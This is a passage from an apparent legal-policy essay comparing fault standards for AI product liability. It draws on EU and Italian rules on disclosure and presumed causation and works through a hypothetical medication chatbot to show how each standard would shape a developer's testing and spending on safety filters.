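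The claimant must still show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, or than the law required. A failure rate above zero doesn't prove this alone. A court could decide that 1 dangerous answer in 5,000 is unacceptable from a product sold for medical advice, but that a rare error is tolerable in a tool that only doctors use. The court therefore still has to judge what is reasonable when it decides whether the product was defective, but nobody has to examine what the managers knew or intended.

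Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. A company whose own test found the failure can hardly use it. Refusing to test does not help a company either, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew.

The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on claims that require fault, but announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The Italian decree partly fills that gap. Under the draft, a court can order a defendant to produce the system's logs, risk records and technical documents if the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses without a good reason, the court weighs the other evidence and treats the claimant's allegations as admitted. If someone breaches a duty under the AI Act and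 harm follows, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant proves otherwise. NT+ Diritto confirms that the adopted decree includes access to technical documents and the presumption of causation.

Under these rules, a patient injured by the medication chatbot could obtain the test report, and the firm would gain little by hiding it. Meta's objection that the rules together leave companies almost no workable defence seems exaggerated, since a company can still show that something else caused the injury, and the court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

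### How each rule would change a developer's decision

The table uses the earlier example of the medication firm, which expects ten injuries a month and is choosing between filters that would each prevent eight of them. It shows how the firm would probably respond to each level of fault if it cared only about its legal costs and every victim could claim compensation.

| Rule | Filter it would buy | What it would do with its failure rate |
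|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | One costing $50,000 a year | Record reasons why the remaining risk is justified, and avoid tests that might reveal more |
| Gross negligence | The $50,000 filter, and perhaps one costing $2 million | Run the tests that most competent developers run, and fix the worst failures |
| Reasonable care | The $2 million filter | Use the rate to work out which safeguards are worth their cost |
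| No fault required | The $2 million filter | Use the rate to set its prices and to decide whether to offer the chatbot at all |

Keeping recklessness as the fault level reserves blame for people who saw the danger and gives developers room to experiment, because an honest mistake doesn't make them liable. But it also gives them an incentive not to test, which a separate duty to test would have to offset.

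*Gross negligence* reduces that incentive because an extreme failure to test can be enough to establish it. It is a reasonable level for a crime such as Italy's, where a conviction can mean years in prison. But if a legislator also uses it for compensation, victims of ordinary carelessness get nothing. It also works poorly while developers have no agreed standards, because a judge can't easily tell how far a company fell short.

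A *reasonable care* standard would in practice require the $2 million filter. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. This standard suits cases where the failure rate is known, because fault depends on what the company could have done about it. But it is too low for a serious crime, because an engineer could go to prison for a mistake that many competent engineers would make.

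If courts removed the fault requirement and treated each dangerous answer as a defect, the firm still wouldn't buy the $12 million filter, because it costs more than the injuries it prevents. But the firm would have to pay $2.4 million a year for the injuries that the cheaper filter misses, so a chatbot that adds only $1 million a year in value wouldn't be worth running. The firm might even withdraw a chatbot that injures fewer people than pharmacists would, because it pays for the injuries the chatbot causes and receives nothing for those it prevents.

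Legislators can set one fault level for prison and another for compensation. If a company must pay for the harm its product causes even if it didn't know about the defect, it gains much less from not testing. The criminal law can then require gross negligence or recklessness while giving companies less reason to stay ignorant of defects. Italy is moving towards this combination, though its criminal offence covers only high-risk systems, while the EU directive covers a much wider range of software.
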